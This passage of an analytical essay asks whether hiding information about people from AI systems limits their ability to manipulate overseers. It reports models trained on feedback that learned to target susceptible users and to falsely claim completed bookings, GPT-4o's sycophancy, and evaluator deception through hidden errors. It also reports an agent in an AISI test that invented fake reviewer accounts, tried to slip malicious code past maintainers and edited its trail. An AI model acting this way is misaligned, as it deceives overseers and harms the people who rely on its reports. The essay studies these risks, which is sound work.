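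This kind of targeting requires very little information. When 2% of users are susceptible, telling them apart from the rest takes only about 0.14 bits per user on average. The targeting also worked when the descriptions didn't say that the susceptible users were gullible. Any clue that separates the groups might therefore be enough, whether or not the model can link it to susceptibility.

The behaviour was hard to detect from average results. With 2% of users susceptible, the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity were no different from before training. Filtering out bad conversations sometimes replaced one harmful behaviour with another. In the booking task, the booking tool failed without users seeing it, and the model learned to say it had made the booking. When another language model screened the training data, the lying stopped, but the model began to talk users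 out of booking.

This model had also learned from human writing before the experiment, so the experiment didn't test what a model ignorant of people could do. The users were simulated, since the experiment might have harmed real ones, and the researchers chose what the simulated users would reward. The experiment shows that a model can learn through training to find a susceptible minority when there is one, but not how common such people are.

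Williams and colleagues point out that paid annotators are usually better protected from manipulation than users. A model normally has no information about the annotator who will judge an answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. That protection weakens when annotators chat with the model themselves, because the conversation reveals things about them. A city could get the same protection by drawing transit reviewers at random after the system submits its plan and keeping their names out of the feedback it receives.

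### The GPT-4o episode

Training on user feedback caused problems in a released product in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April.

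The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases the model's memory of past conversations made the sycophancy worse. An earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

OpenAI's pre-release tests had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but the company released it because of the positive results. Those results partly measured user approval, which sycophancy increases, so they were poor evidence that nothing was wrong.

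OpenAI made several changes in the same update and calls its explanation an early assessment, so nobody can say how much of the effect came from the ratings alone. GPT-4o also already knew a great deal about people. The episode is better evidence about overseers, since it shows that a company can approve a model because of a fault it needed to catch.

### Overseers who see only part of what happened

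The robot hand and the failed bookings both depended on something that the evaluator couldn't see. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, built a general theory of such cases. In their model, an AI system acts in full view of the facts, while the evaluator sees only some of them and forms a belief about the rest. She rates what she believes happened. Training therefore maximises how good the system's behaviour looks to her:

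apparent value = average of the true value over everything she thinks may have happened

One of their examples is a system that installs software and can hide its error messages. Suppose an installation succeeds 60% of the time, and a success is worth 5 points and a failure −5 (these numbers are invented). Hiding errors subtracts a point whether or not the installation succeeds, because it makes later repairs harder. Installing the software without hiding errors is then worth 1 point on average, and hiding them reduces that to 0.

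The evaluator sees only a log. If it shows a success, she gives 5 points, whether or not the system hides its errors. If it shows an error, she gives −5. If it shows neither, she assigns probability h to a hidden failure, worth −6 points, and the remaining probability to the system never having tried, worth 0. Honest installation still averages 1 point in her ratings, but hiding errors averages 3 − 2.4h. Hiding errors therefore gets a higher average rating whenever h is below about 83%, so training will favour it unless she is very suspicious.

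The system needs to learn only whether her suspicion is above or below that threshold, which is a single yes/no fact. It doesn't need to know why she trusts a silent log, or that she is a person.

If a suspicious evaluator assumes that silence means the system did nothing, training may favour long, detailed logs that waste her time. Lang and colleagues call this "overjustification" and compare it to a student who spends an hour-long meeting with a supervisor describing last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. They call the opposite problem, in which a system makes its work look better than it is, "deceptive inflation". They prove that if the facts fully determine what the evaluator sees, a system that looks best to her but isn't must show at least one of these problems when compared with a system that is best but doesn't look it.

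The theorem assumes that the evaluator doesn't know how the system behaves. If she knew exactly how it behaved and reasoned perfectly, her average ratings would be right even if she saw nothing. Real evaluators fall far short of this, but they can get closer by checking a few cases in full and learning how often the system has failed when the log shows no error.

Developers could instead tell the training procedure what the evaluator can and can't see. In four small simulated cases, this led to the best behaviour three times, though the researchers attribute one of those to luck. Ordinary RLHF never led to the best behaviour. Even with unlimited feedback, the method can fail because the evaluator's preferences remain unclear. If she can't tell an honest success from a success with error-hiding switched on, she gives both the same rating, so her feedback reveals only the average value she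 places on them.

This remedy is awkward for a restricted system because it requires a model of what the evaluator believes. Developers would have to either give the system the kind of information they are trying to withhold, or keep the correction in a separate part of training that the system can't read.

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) prove in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that even an assistant that wants exactly what its user wants may sometimes have reason to limit what she sees. It might do so to signal something that only it knows, to find out what she prefers, or to spare her details that would lead her to make mistakes. If she can tell the assistant what she prefers, it no longer has a reason to hide things to find that out. An auditor who finds that a system has left something out therefore needs to ask why before concluding that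 it is manipulative.

### Judging results and judging reasoning

Letting the evaluator see more can reduce these problems, but it also reveals more about her to the system. With outcome feedback, she judges only a result, such as whether a proof is valid, while with process feedback she judges the reasoning that led to it. A single valid-or-invalid verdict on a 40-step proof carries at most 1 bit of information, while a verdict on every step can carry up to 40 bits.

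In a conversation with Garrabrant, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah said he thought that results in physics could be fairly independent of people, but that nobody has a human-independent standard for judging reasoning. Feedback on reasoning would therefore contain a lot of information about the people who give it. He guessed that process feedback on a physics task would multiply the information about people in the training signal by ten, though he said he had made up the number. For a task such as sales or marketing, which already involves a lot of information about people, he guessed an increase of about 1%.

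Shah's numbers aren't measurements, but their direction seems right, which leaves developers with a difficult trade-off. A reviewer who reads every step should catch more errors. If that lowers the blind success rate from 30% to 1%, the minimum information needed for a 90% success rate rises from about 1.15 bits to 5.5. The 40 verdicts on a single proof could in principle supply the extra bits, although most of their information would be about the proof, not the reviewer. Shah was unenthusiastic about the leading oversight methods without process feedback.

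Feedback on outcomes still reveals information about people if people judge those outcomes. The robot hand learned its trick from outcome feedback alone. When Wen and colleagues trained their models on correctness instead of imitations of hurried evaluators, the models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. People had also set this standard of correctness by writing the tests and settling the answers, but they had worked without a time limit and so made fewer mistakes for a model to learn.

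Separately from his objection to security through obscurity, Christiano argued that training an AI to answer people's questions already gives it enough information to work out how humans see the world, so hiding other data about people wouldn't prevent this. Suppose an AI monitors a transit tunnel and represents it as water pressures at a million points. To answer whether the tunnel is flooded, the AI has to learn which patterns of pressure people would call a flood, and it learns a little more about this each time its trainers mark an answer right or wrong.

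He worried that a system might then report what people would believe instead of what is true. Suppose trainers label 10,000 answers using the tunnel's cameras, and the cameras miss a flood in 200 cases. A system that always tells the truth will disagree with the labels in those cases, while one that predicts what a person watching the cameras would say will agree every time. Training will therefore favour the second system if it can learn to make those predictions.

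Those labels carry up to 10,000 bits. Much of that information is about the tunnel, but the total is slightly more than the roughly 9,000 bits estimated to teach a system 30 missing concepts about people. Developers can avoid supplying this information when a program can check the answers, as with formal proofs, but whether a tunnel is safe to enter depends partly on what people mean by "safe".

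## How far can people be steered with a simple model or a few personal facts?

A system that knows something about its overseers still has to change their decisions. Researchers have measured how far people's choices and opinions move when someone uses a simple model of them, a list of common biases or a few personal details. Almost none of the people in these experiments were reviewing anything important, so the results are better evidence about people in general than about trained overseers.

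### A program trained to steer choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built programs that learned to steer people in three simple tasks. For each task, they trained a small recurrent neural network to predict a person's next action from the earlier ones, using records of people whom nobody was trying to steer. A second network, the adversary, then learned by trial and error to steer the first. Finally, they tested the adversary on new people.

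Practising on a model saves much time, because the adversaries needed hundreds of thousands of training steps. The adversary was a larger network than the model, but it had learned about people only through the model, so before the first volunteer arrived it contained no more information about people than the model did. The researchers considered models with at most ten units, which would take a few thousand bits by the earlier conversion.

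In the choice task, people picked the left or the right square 100 times, and a smiling face appeared whenever they earned a cent. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay. It tried to make people prefer one square, the target, but had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each.

The researchers trained the model on the choices of 484 people. The 157 new people who faced the adversary picked the target square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect when both squares offer equal rewards. The adversary tended to put the target square's rewards where people would find them and the other square's rewards where people would miss them. It could do this because it received a running summary of each person's choices.

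The second task tested attention. People had to press a key when they saw a common symbol, which appeared in 90% of 350 trials, and do nothing when they saw a rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the symbols and had no information about the person doing the task. It put more of the rare symbols towards the end, probably because the 770 people whose data was used to build the model had made more mistakes on them late in the session. With the adversary's order, 139 new people made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

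Two extra errors in 350 trials is a small effect, but this task is the closest of the three to an overseer's work, because reviewers also look for rare problems in a long series of ordinary cases. The adversary's main advantage was knowing that people make more errors as they go on, a single general fact that takes very few bits to state.

In the third task, volunteers played an investor who received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could send some of it to a trustee, played by the adversary. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the trustee chose how much to return. An adversary trained for profit made large repayments at first, then cut them sharply, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a trustee that chose its repayments at random. The same method can also serve a fair aim, since another adversary, trained to equalise earnings, left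 a smaller gap between the players than the random trustee did.

An overseer who checks less carefully after a run of good plans is like the investor. A system could work out part of the profitable strategy from incentives alone, because a repayment in the last round can't attract further investment. But it would need evidence about people to know how much a generous repayment increases trust, and the researchers got that evidence from 232 volunteers.

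The choice task also gives an idea of how much the human data helped. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the reward from each option. This adversary got Q-learning programs to pick the target 73% of the time. But in simulations against the model of people, it succeeded only 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the adversary trained on that model.

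A restricted system could know all about Q-learning, since it is mathematics. If it assumed that people learn the same way, it would get some advantage over an even split, but less than a third of the advantage that human data made possible. This fits the earlier finding that general reasoning about limited minds narrows the search but doesn't finish it.

The adversary did better in simulation (76%) than with real people (70%). Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the new volunteers may have differed from those who supplied the data. A model of ordinary behaviour can also become unreliable when an adversary pushes people into situations they rarely met before. The same problem would affect a system that studied a reviewer's verdicts on honest plans and then began submitting dishonest ones.

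### A contest between models and rules of thumb

The choice task came from Dan and Loewenstein's *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019). They launched an academic competition to test whether quantitative models of choice can be used to influence people more efficiently than the qualitative principles psychologists usually rely on. Teams designed reward schedules for the two options, again with 25 rewards of one cent for each. Some schedules were fixed in advance and others responded to the participant's choices. The organisers recruited 3,521 people and assigned each person one schedule.

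Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, report that their entry beat all the others. It used the qualitative idea that people are drawn to regularity even when it earns them nothing extra. The target option paid out in an easy-to-follow pattern, with gradually longer gaps between rewards. The pattern stopped if the participant tried the other option and started again when the participant came back. Across two nearly identical versions, the 262 participants chose the target 69.8% of the time.

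That is almost exactly the score of the adversary that Dezfouli and colleagues trained on data from 484 people. A programmer could state the rule in a paragraph. A 400-letter paragraph would hold about 400 bits by Shannon's estimate for printed English, though the reader would also have to know English and what it is like to notice a pattern. Its inventors drew on years of psychological research into regularity, so finding the rule took much more work than its length suggests.

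*Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, 2025), the organisers' report, concludes that choice engineering, which uses quantitative models, was the most successful way to shape behaviour in the task. This is hard to reconcile with a qualitative rule having won, unless the organisers judged the fixed schedules separately from the responsive ones. Either way, the best entries moved people 15 to 20 percentage points from an even split without offering them anything extra.

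The runner-up was a fixed schedule that scored about five points less than the winning rule. It ignored what each participant was doing, so its roughly 15-point effect came entirely from knowledge about people in general. If no fixed schedule could have done much better, watching the individual added only about five points.

Participants had little reason to guard against being steered. Under the winning rule, people who divided their choices fairly evenly collected 28 rewards on average and the others collected 24.6, so a strong preference for one side cost about three cents. Participants also didn't know that an algorithm was trying to influence them, whereas a reviewer at least knows that a plan's author wants her to approve it.

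### What a list of known biases is worth

Psychology textbooks describe dozens of biases, and training on ordinary human writing exposes a system to all of them. Nudges are attempts to use this knowledge by changing how options appear. A well-known example is setting a default option. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite research in which making organ donation the default raised willingness to donate by 16% to 57%.

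In a 2022 meta-analysis, Stephanie Mertens and colleagues combined more than 200 studies of nudges and found an average effect of d = 0.43. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. At 0.43, a randomly chosen person who had been nudged would score higher than a randomly chosen person who hadn't about 62% of the time.

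Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed the data the same year and corrected for publication bias. Journals prefer clear positive results, so experiments in which a nudge did nothing often stay unpublished, which makes the average of published studies too high. After the correction, the average effect was d = 0.04, with a plausible range from 0.00 to 0.14. At 0.04, the nudged person would score higher about 51% of the time, and at 0.14, about 54%.

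So general knowledge of human biases may help a system very little if the system applies it indiscriminately. But an average effect near zero can include a few nudges that work well among many that don't. A system that could pick out the effective ones would do much better than the average, but it would need evidence about particular people and settings, which a textbook list of biases doesn't supply.

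There are also many nudges the system can't use. For example, a city decides whether a plan goes ahead if the reviewer does nothing, and the system that wrote the plan can't change that default unless somebody also lets it design the approval process.

### One description for everyone

In 1949 the psychologist Bertram Forer reported a classroom experiment that required no personal facts. He gave 39 students a personality questionnaire and a week later handed each of them a supposedly individual assessment. All the assessments were identical, and he had taken most of the statements from an astrology book. On average, the students rated how well the description fitted them at about 4.3 out of 5.

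The description contained no information about how the students differed, yet nearly all of them accepted it. Its blind success rate was so high that information about an individual could hardly have improved it. The students probably accepted the description partly because they believed it was about them, and Forer could create that belief just by telling them so.

But people accept a mostly agreeable description of themselves much more readily than a transit plan. The students had no other description to compare it with, lost nothing by agreeing, and had good reason to trust their lecturer. They also had little to check, because the statements fit almost everybody, whereas a reviewer can check a ridership forecast against last year's passenger numbers.

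### Six facts about a stranger

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people in the US debate a political or social question online with another person or with GPT-4. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

The odds that participants moved towards their opponent's view were about 80% higher when the opponent was GPT-4 with the six facts than when it was a human without them. When GPT-4 didn't have the facts either, the odds were about 20% higher, a difference that could be due to chance. If 40% of participants moved towards a human opponent's view, an 80% increase in the odds would raise that to about 55%, and a 20% increase would raise it to about 44%.

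Six facts with four equally common values each would hold 12 bits. By the formula d(q||p), going from 44% to 55% requires at least 0.03 bits about each person, if 44% was the best GPT-4 could do without the facts. So GPT-4 probably wasn't limited by the number of bits it received. Knowing that somebody is 52 and votes Republican helps only if one also knows which arguments appeal to such people, and GPT-4 had learned that in training. A restricted system would lack that background, so it couldn't use the same six facts.

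A much larger experiment found less benefit from personal data. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) tested 19 language models on about 77,000 people in the UK. Personalisation raised the models' effect by less than one point on a 100-point scale of agreement. Further training for persuasiveness increased some models' effect by up to 51%, and changing their instructions increased it by up to 27%. Telling the model to give plenty of facts and evidence worked especially well.

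The two experiments don't flatly contradict each other. Salvi and colleagues divided their 900 participants among many conditions, so their estimate is imprecise, and the true increase in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to more than 100%. They also used a different measure and a structured debate. Still, the other experiment's larger sample makes it more likely that a few demographic facts do little to help a persuader that already has good general arguments.

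### Volume as a substitute for knowledge

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled human persuaders. The researchers, several of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants discussed a UK policy by text with a stranger, either a person or an AI model, and rated the policy from 0 to 100 before and after.

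AI raised agreement by about 14 points compared with a chat about a neutral topic. Random members of the public raised it by 4.7 points and professional canvassers by 6.9. Debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition raised it by 8.3, even though they had chosen the issues and prepared in advance. They raised it by 9.7 after two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. No individual persuader's estimated effect was higher than the AI average.

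The researchers then made the AI match the debaters' message length and response time. It normally wrote 294 words in under a second, whereas the debaters had averaged 54 words in about 95 seconds. Under these limits, the AI's effect fell by about 4 points, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Personal knowledge can't easily explain the drop, since the AI was talking to strangers in both cases.

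The slower AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation and the faster one about 37. Across the human and AI conditions, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. This is a correlation among 13 group averages, and the experiment changed length and speed together, so it doesn't prove that the claims caused the effect.

One explanation that Hackenburg and colleagues consider is that a larger number of claims may be more likely to include one that a particular listener finds convincing. If each claim independently had a 3% chance of winning over a listener, 12 claims would succeed about 31% of the time and 37 claims about 68%, even if the persuader knew nothing about the listener. If this explanation is right, an AI system can compensate for knowing little about a reviewer by making more claims.

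The participants were poor at noticing false claims. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Inaccurate claims were also about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. A reviewer who can look things up should do better, but 37 claims take about three times as long to check as 12. Limiting the length of the system's reports would therefore help the reviewer, even if it didn't limit what the system knows.

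In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased donations by 6.6 pence, and AI increased them by 21.3 pence. People will therefore act on what an AI tells them, at least when the action costs less than a pound.

Most of the effect on opinions wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, AI's effect among those who answered had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. This decay protects voters more than reviewers, because voters may have months to reconsider before an election. A reviewer's change of mind no longer matters much once she has approved a plan and construction has started.

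The table lists these results. The effects are in different units, and some are measured against chance or another group.

| Study | People tested | Information or advantage | Effect with it | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dezfouli and colleagues, choice task | 157 | Model of 484 other people, plus the person's choices so far | Target chosen 70% of the time | 50% for an even split |
| Shani-Narkiss and colleagues, same task | 262 | Rule about patterns, plus the person's choices so far | Target chosen 69.8% of the time | 50% for an even split |
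| Dezfouli and colleagues, attention task | 139 | Model of 770 other people | 11.7 errors | 9.5 errors in random order |
| Forer | 39 | Nothing about the individual | Rated 4.3 out of 5 | None |
| Salvi and colleagues | 900 in all | Six personal facts | Odds about 80% above a human opponent's | About 20% above without the facts |
| *The levers of political persuasion* | About 77,000 in all | Personal information | Less than 1 point extra | Same models without it |
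| Hackenburg and colleagues, opinions | 4,055 in three experiments | Long, instant messages | About 14 points | About 10 points at human speed |

### From opinions to approvals

Shifting someone's opinion doesn't always win their approval. If a reviewer approves any plan she rates above 50, a 14-point rise changes her verdict only when her initial rating is between 36 and 50. But some people moved much more than the average. Of the participants who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders.

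It is also hard to say that someone who changes her mind about a policy has made a mistake, whereas a false step in a proof is wrong whatever anyone thinks of it. Expertise might help people resist persuasion too, although the evidence is modest. AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less.

A quiz experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues comes closer to a reviewer's job, because the questions had right answers and participants could earn a bonus for accuracy. Clark writes in issue 414 of his AI research newsletter, *Import AI*, that 1,242 people in the US answered trivia questions and made short-term forecasts. Some worked alone, and others exchanged messages with a person or an AI trying to lead them to a particular answer. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than paid human persuaders at leading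 people to both correct and false answers.

So a financial incentive to be right didn't protect people, just as it didn't protect the evaluators whom Wen and colleagues paid for correct judgements. However, participants who dealt with the AI became harder to persuade as the quiz went on. The researchers suggest that people may have come to recognise its style, even without realising they were talking to a machine. An overseer who reads the same system's reports every week has far more opportunity to learn its style than somebody who takes one quiz. But she could also grow used to the system and trust it more, as investors did in the trust game when early repayments were generous.

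None of these people had the power to let a harmful plan go ahead, but in July 2026 an AI agent tried to influence someone who did. This happened during an AISI test of how well AI agents carry out cyberattacks in a simulated network. AISI had given the agents Internet access and switched off some of their safety filters. According to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*, agents took unsanctioned action against real targets in 10 of 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

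In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. The project's maintainers count as overseers here because they review proposed changes and accept or reject them. The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests, creating fake identities* (2026) reports that the agent researched the maintainers and created several fake accounts. One account claimed to have reviewed the code and found no malware, and another thanked it for its independent review. When somebody publicly questioned the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A maintainer still spotted the malicious code and rejected it.

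The agent's model had learned from a vast amount of human writing, and the agent had looked up the particular people it needed to convince. This information wasn't enough, probably because the maintainer could read the code, and the false accounts could change only what people said about it. The agent also had to repair its story after a stranger had raised the alarm, which is harder than convincing someone who suspects nothing.

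One rejection is weak evidence about how often such attempts fail, since even a method that works nine times in ten will fail on its first try one time in ten. An agent can also repeat the attempt with little effort. If each maintainer had a 5% chance of accepting malicious code, an agent that approached 50 of them independently would succeed at least once about 92% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to an organisation with many reviewers if a system can choose which of them to approach or try another after a rejection.

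AISI says that nobody told the agent to deceive, and that the deception was a by-product of pursuing the task. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that the institute isn't certain when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional scenario. That uncertainty matters for judging the agent's intent, but the maintainer had to make the same decision either way.

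The false accounts also suggest a weakness in requiring several approvals, because an agent that can invent reviewers can supply some of the approvals itself. Sending a plan to more people protects a city only if the city chooses those people and knows who they are.

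## Which dangers does withholding information about people prevent?

Withholding information about people could be worthwhile even if manipulation remained possible, because it affects how much overseers can infer from their own approval. Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) argue in *Thoughts on Human Models* that when a system knows little about the people who approve its work, their approval is better evidence that the work is good.

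### What an approval is worth

Suppose 20% of a system's transit plans are good, and 90% of the good ones look good to the reviewer. The value of her approval depends on how many of the bad plans also look good. If 10% of them do, she approves 18 good plans and 8 bad ones out of every 100 she reviews, so an approved plan has a 69% chance of being good. If 60% of them do, she approves 18 good plans and 48 bad ones, and the chance drops to 27%, not much better than the 20% chance for a plan picked at random. Her verdict provides about 0.36 bits of information about a plan's quality in the first case and only about 0.05 bits in the second.

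A system that knows only about transit can do little to favour bad plans that look good. One that also knows what reviewers approve can favour them, and Kumar and Garrabrant expect it to fool people to the extent that a good-looking bad plan is easier to produce than a good one. They compare this to teaching to the test. A student's score is a fairly good measure of what she knows if she has studied the material, but if she has studied past tests, it mainly shows that she can pass tests. They want the audit to be independent, meaning that the system's outputs and the reviewer's judgement should have as little mutual information as possible beyond what comes from the plan's quality.

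The percentages in this example are invented, but training on approval can substantially raise the share of bad work that looks good. In one of Wen and colleagues' experiments, it raised the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted from 41% to 65%.

Withholding information about people from a system doesn't make the audit fully independent. If developers responded to a rejected plan only by asking the same system for more plans until one passed, an approved plan would still have a 69% chance of being good, because each new plan would have the same odds. But they usually look for the cause of the rejection and change the system. This fixes the flaws that reviewers notice and leaves the rest, so after several versions the remaining flaws tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Kumar and Garrabrant call this "outer-loop optimisation". They consider it less worrying than a system that aims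 at approval, because outer-loop optimisation acts less often.

An ignorant system may also design worse plans. If only 4% of its plans were good, and 10% of the bad ones looked good, an approved plan would have a 27% chance of being good, the same as with the knowledgeable system. So ignorance makes approval better evidence that a plan is good only if the system stays reasonably competent.

Kumar and Garrabrant are also concerned about bugs. A programming slip could reverse the sign of a system's goal, so that it pursues the opposite of what its developers intended. A system meant to solve puzzles would then fail at puzzles, but one meant to satisfy human preferences would work against them, with detailed knowledge of what they are. Outsiders could also use threats against what people value to pressure an AI that accurately represents and cares about those values. The worst outcomes seem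 to depend on information about people, so a system without that information is less likely to produce them by accident.

### Telling physics apart from manipulation

In a conversation with Shah published in 2021, Garrabrant said that an observer would find it hard to tell modelling people from manipulating them. He had come to think this was the best reason for avoiding human models, though the essay had left it out. He thought that with 20 years of effort, researchers might learn to distinguish a system thinking about physics from one thinking about people, but he saw no hope of distinguishing a system that models people to manipulate them from one that models them for a legitimate purpose.

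An alarm that goes off whenever a system thinks about people is more useful if the system's work rarely requires such thinking. Suppose a system does 10,000 tasks and attempts manipulation in one. If it works on physics, and the alarm goes off by mistake in 1% of its tasks, investigators have about 100 false alarms to check along with the real one. If it plans transit and has good reason to think about passengers in every task, the alarm goes off 10,000 times and doesn't help investigators find the manipulation. They would need an alarm that detects only manipulation, and the probe that Wen and colleagues built to catch misleading answers did little better than chance.

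This argument depends on tools for recognising thoughts about people, which nobody has shown to work reliably on very capable systems. Somebody must also decide which thoughts count as being about people. Garrabrant said that mutual information with people was not quite the right test. Someone in the audience suggested counting only the information that physics and other background facts don't already provide. Another person asked about reasoning about agents in general, which might let a system plan an attack on whoever is running it without knowing that they are human. Garrabrant thought such reasoning was already scary, though less so than reasoning about people, and he didn't know whether a very capable system could work without it.

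Shah agreed that a system is harder to oversee when its legitimate work is close to manipulation, although he was much more optimistic about oversight in general.

### Usefulness and oversight

Shah objected mainly that withholding information about people sacrifices too much usefulness. In a reply to the essay, he measured this loss in bits. An AI could behave in an enormous number of ways, and each bit of information about what people want rules out half of them. The most useful systems will be those that get the most such bits and interpret them correctly. But a system that knows in detail what people want must understand people well, which brings back all the problems that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to avoid.

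This objection assumes that all information about people is equally dangerous, which may be false. Kumar and Garrabrant distinguish what people want from the procedures they use to judge whether they got it, and their audit argument is about the procedures. A system could learn that passengers dislike long walks between platforms without learning that the reviewer skips the drainage appendix. In practice, though, developers usually convey what they want through somebody's judgements, so the system gets both kinds of information together.

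Shah also doubted that developers would accept a less useful system while others were building more useful ones. He thought withholding would matter mainly if one developer gained a large lead or if governments coordinated very strongly. Garrabrant replied that a system limited to physics might still produce a decisive technology, such as highly detailed brain scanning, which people could then use to build safer kinds of AI. He gave this only a small chance, but thought it deserved attention because few people were working on it. Shah accepted that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, shows that an AI can do some excellent science without human models, but he would still bet against a general scientific reasoner that hadn't learned to reason from people. He thought oversight with human models was over a hundred times more likely to succeed.

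Withholding information about people also makes it harder to supervise how a system reasons. The system could learn a lot about people from their judgements of reasoning, so those judgements have to be withheld. It must then discover its own way of thinking, which may be alien and hard to check. *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* takes the opposite approach and proposes modelling what evaluators believe about an AI's behaviour, so that the training procedure can interpret their mistaken feedback.

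Garrabrant answered that the two approaches carry different kinds of risk. One could produce reasoning that nobody has supervised, and the other could produce a system that knows how to deceive its supervisors. He wasn't sure which was worse and wanted researchers to work on both.

Shah and Garrabrant came closer to agreeing about how long a system would stay ignorant of people. Shah thought a system that knew only science would probably be the safer option if it was somewhat more intelligent than people, because it couldn't successfully betray them without understanding them. He found the same system much more frightening if it became vastly more intelligent. It might want resources, which would give it a reason to study the outside world, including people, and it might learn about them very quickly. Garrabrant said he didn't want anyone to rely on this approach forever.

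### Is ignorance just obscurity?

Christiano compared withholding information to "security through obscurity", which means relying on an attacker not knowing how a system works. Cryptographers assume that attackers know how a cipher works, and they rely only on keeping a key secret. Christiano was less willing to rely on a fixed set of hidden facts than on measures that resemble a key or give the defender more computing power than the attacker.

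Christiano's objection is strongest against hiding what people have in common, and weaker against hiding which person will judge the work. People can't replace human psychology the way they can replace a stolen key, so a system that learns that tired readers skip appendices has learned something about every future reviewer. The name of the next reviewer is much more like a key, because a city can draw it at random for each plan and draw again if it leaks.

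Developers would also find it hard to check whether they had hidden anything. A comment on Christiano's essay describes an obvious test, in which a second model tries to extract facts about people from the system's internal states, and developers train the system until the second model fails. But if the second model already knows those facts, its correct answers don't show that the system knows them too. If it doesn't know them and has little time to learn, the system might store the facts in a form the second model can't read.

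Christiano acknowledged that his specific arguments for why honest AI is hard to train fail if information is hidden from the AI, and he could imagine returning to this approach if others failed.

The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes raised a related problem with systems built from separate parts. Developers might switch off the part for dealing with people, but a system capable enough to be useful still needs a general ability to learn new skills, such as repairing a machine that nobody has invented yet. Byrnes expects the system to use that ability to rebuild the missing social skill from scratch, since manipulating people helps with almost any goal.

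But a general learner can rebuild a skill only from evidence or by deriving it from what it already knows, and knowing physics isn't enough to work out the details of what reviewers overlook. Byrnes's objection therefore applies mainly to a system that can observe people or has data about them. He separately considered curating the data so that a system doesn't know people exist. He criticised this approach because information leaks and because he couldn't see what such a system would be good for. He preferred a detector that makes the system averse to any thought of manipulating people. He thought researchers could build one that mostly works, but perhaps not one that always works.

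One reader thought the claim that modelling people is close to manipulating them sounded like magical thinking. He imagined a police analyst who uses a simple statistical model to predict which crimes detectives will solve, and asked whether she should abandon the project because her model is too close to one that plans the perfect crime.

Her model is harmless because it only makes predictions, and a person can read its few numbers. But those numbers would also be useful to a criminal, since they show which crimes go unsolved. Dezfouli and colleagues went from prediction to influence by training one network to steer people, with a second network that predicted people for it to practise on. This took a lot of computation but no further information about people. So a predictive model won't turn into a manipulative one by itself, but whoever has the model already has much of the information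 needed for manipulation. Garrabrant likewise said he wasn't mainly worried about one spontaneously turning into the other.

### Sorting dangers by the information they need

Different kinds of manipulation require very different information, although the arguments so far have been about manipulation as a single danger. The following classification is an inference from the evidence in the earlier sections, and Kumar, Garrabrant and their critics don't use it.

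| Danger | Information the system needs | Effect of withholding information about people |
|---|---|---|
| Using a personal secret as a threat | The secret, and a way to communicate the threat | Strong, unless the system can look up the secret |
| Persuading a reviewer with words | A language, and some idea of what persuades people | Strong if the system has no human language |
| Flattering a known reviewer | A few facts about her, plus a general model of people | Moderate, and weaker if feedback identifies her |
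| Flawed work that passes inspection | Which kinds of flaw reviewers miss | Weak once the system learns from verdicts |
| Harm that needs nobody's consent | Facts about physics, software or the task itself | Almost none |

Secrets are the easiest information to protect. An AI system can't deduce a reviewer's hidden debt from the laws of nature or from what reviewers have in common. If a guess has a one-in-a-million chance of matching a real secret, the system needs at least 17.5 bits of information about the person to be right nine times in ten. It could make a vague threat without knowing any secret, but it would need language and an idea of what people fear.

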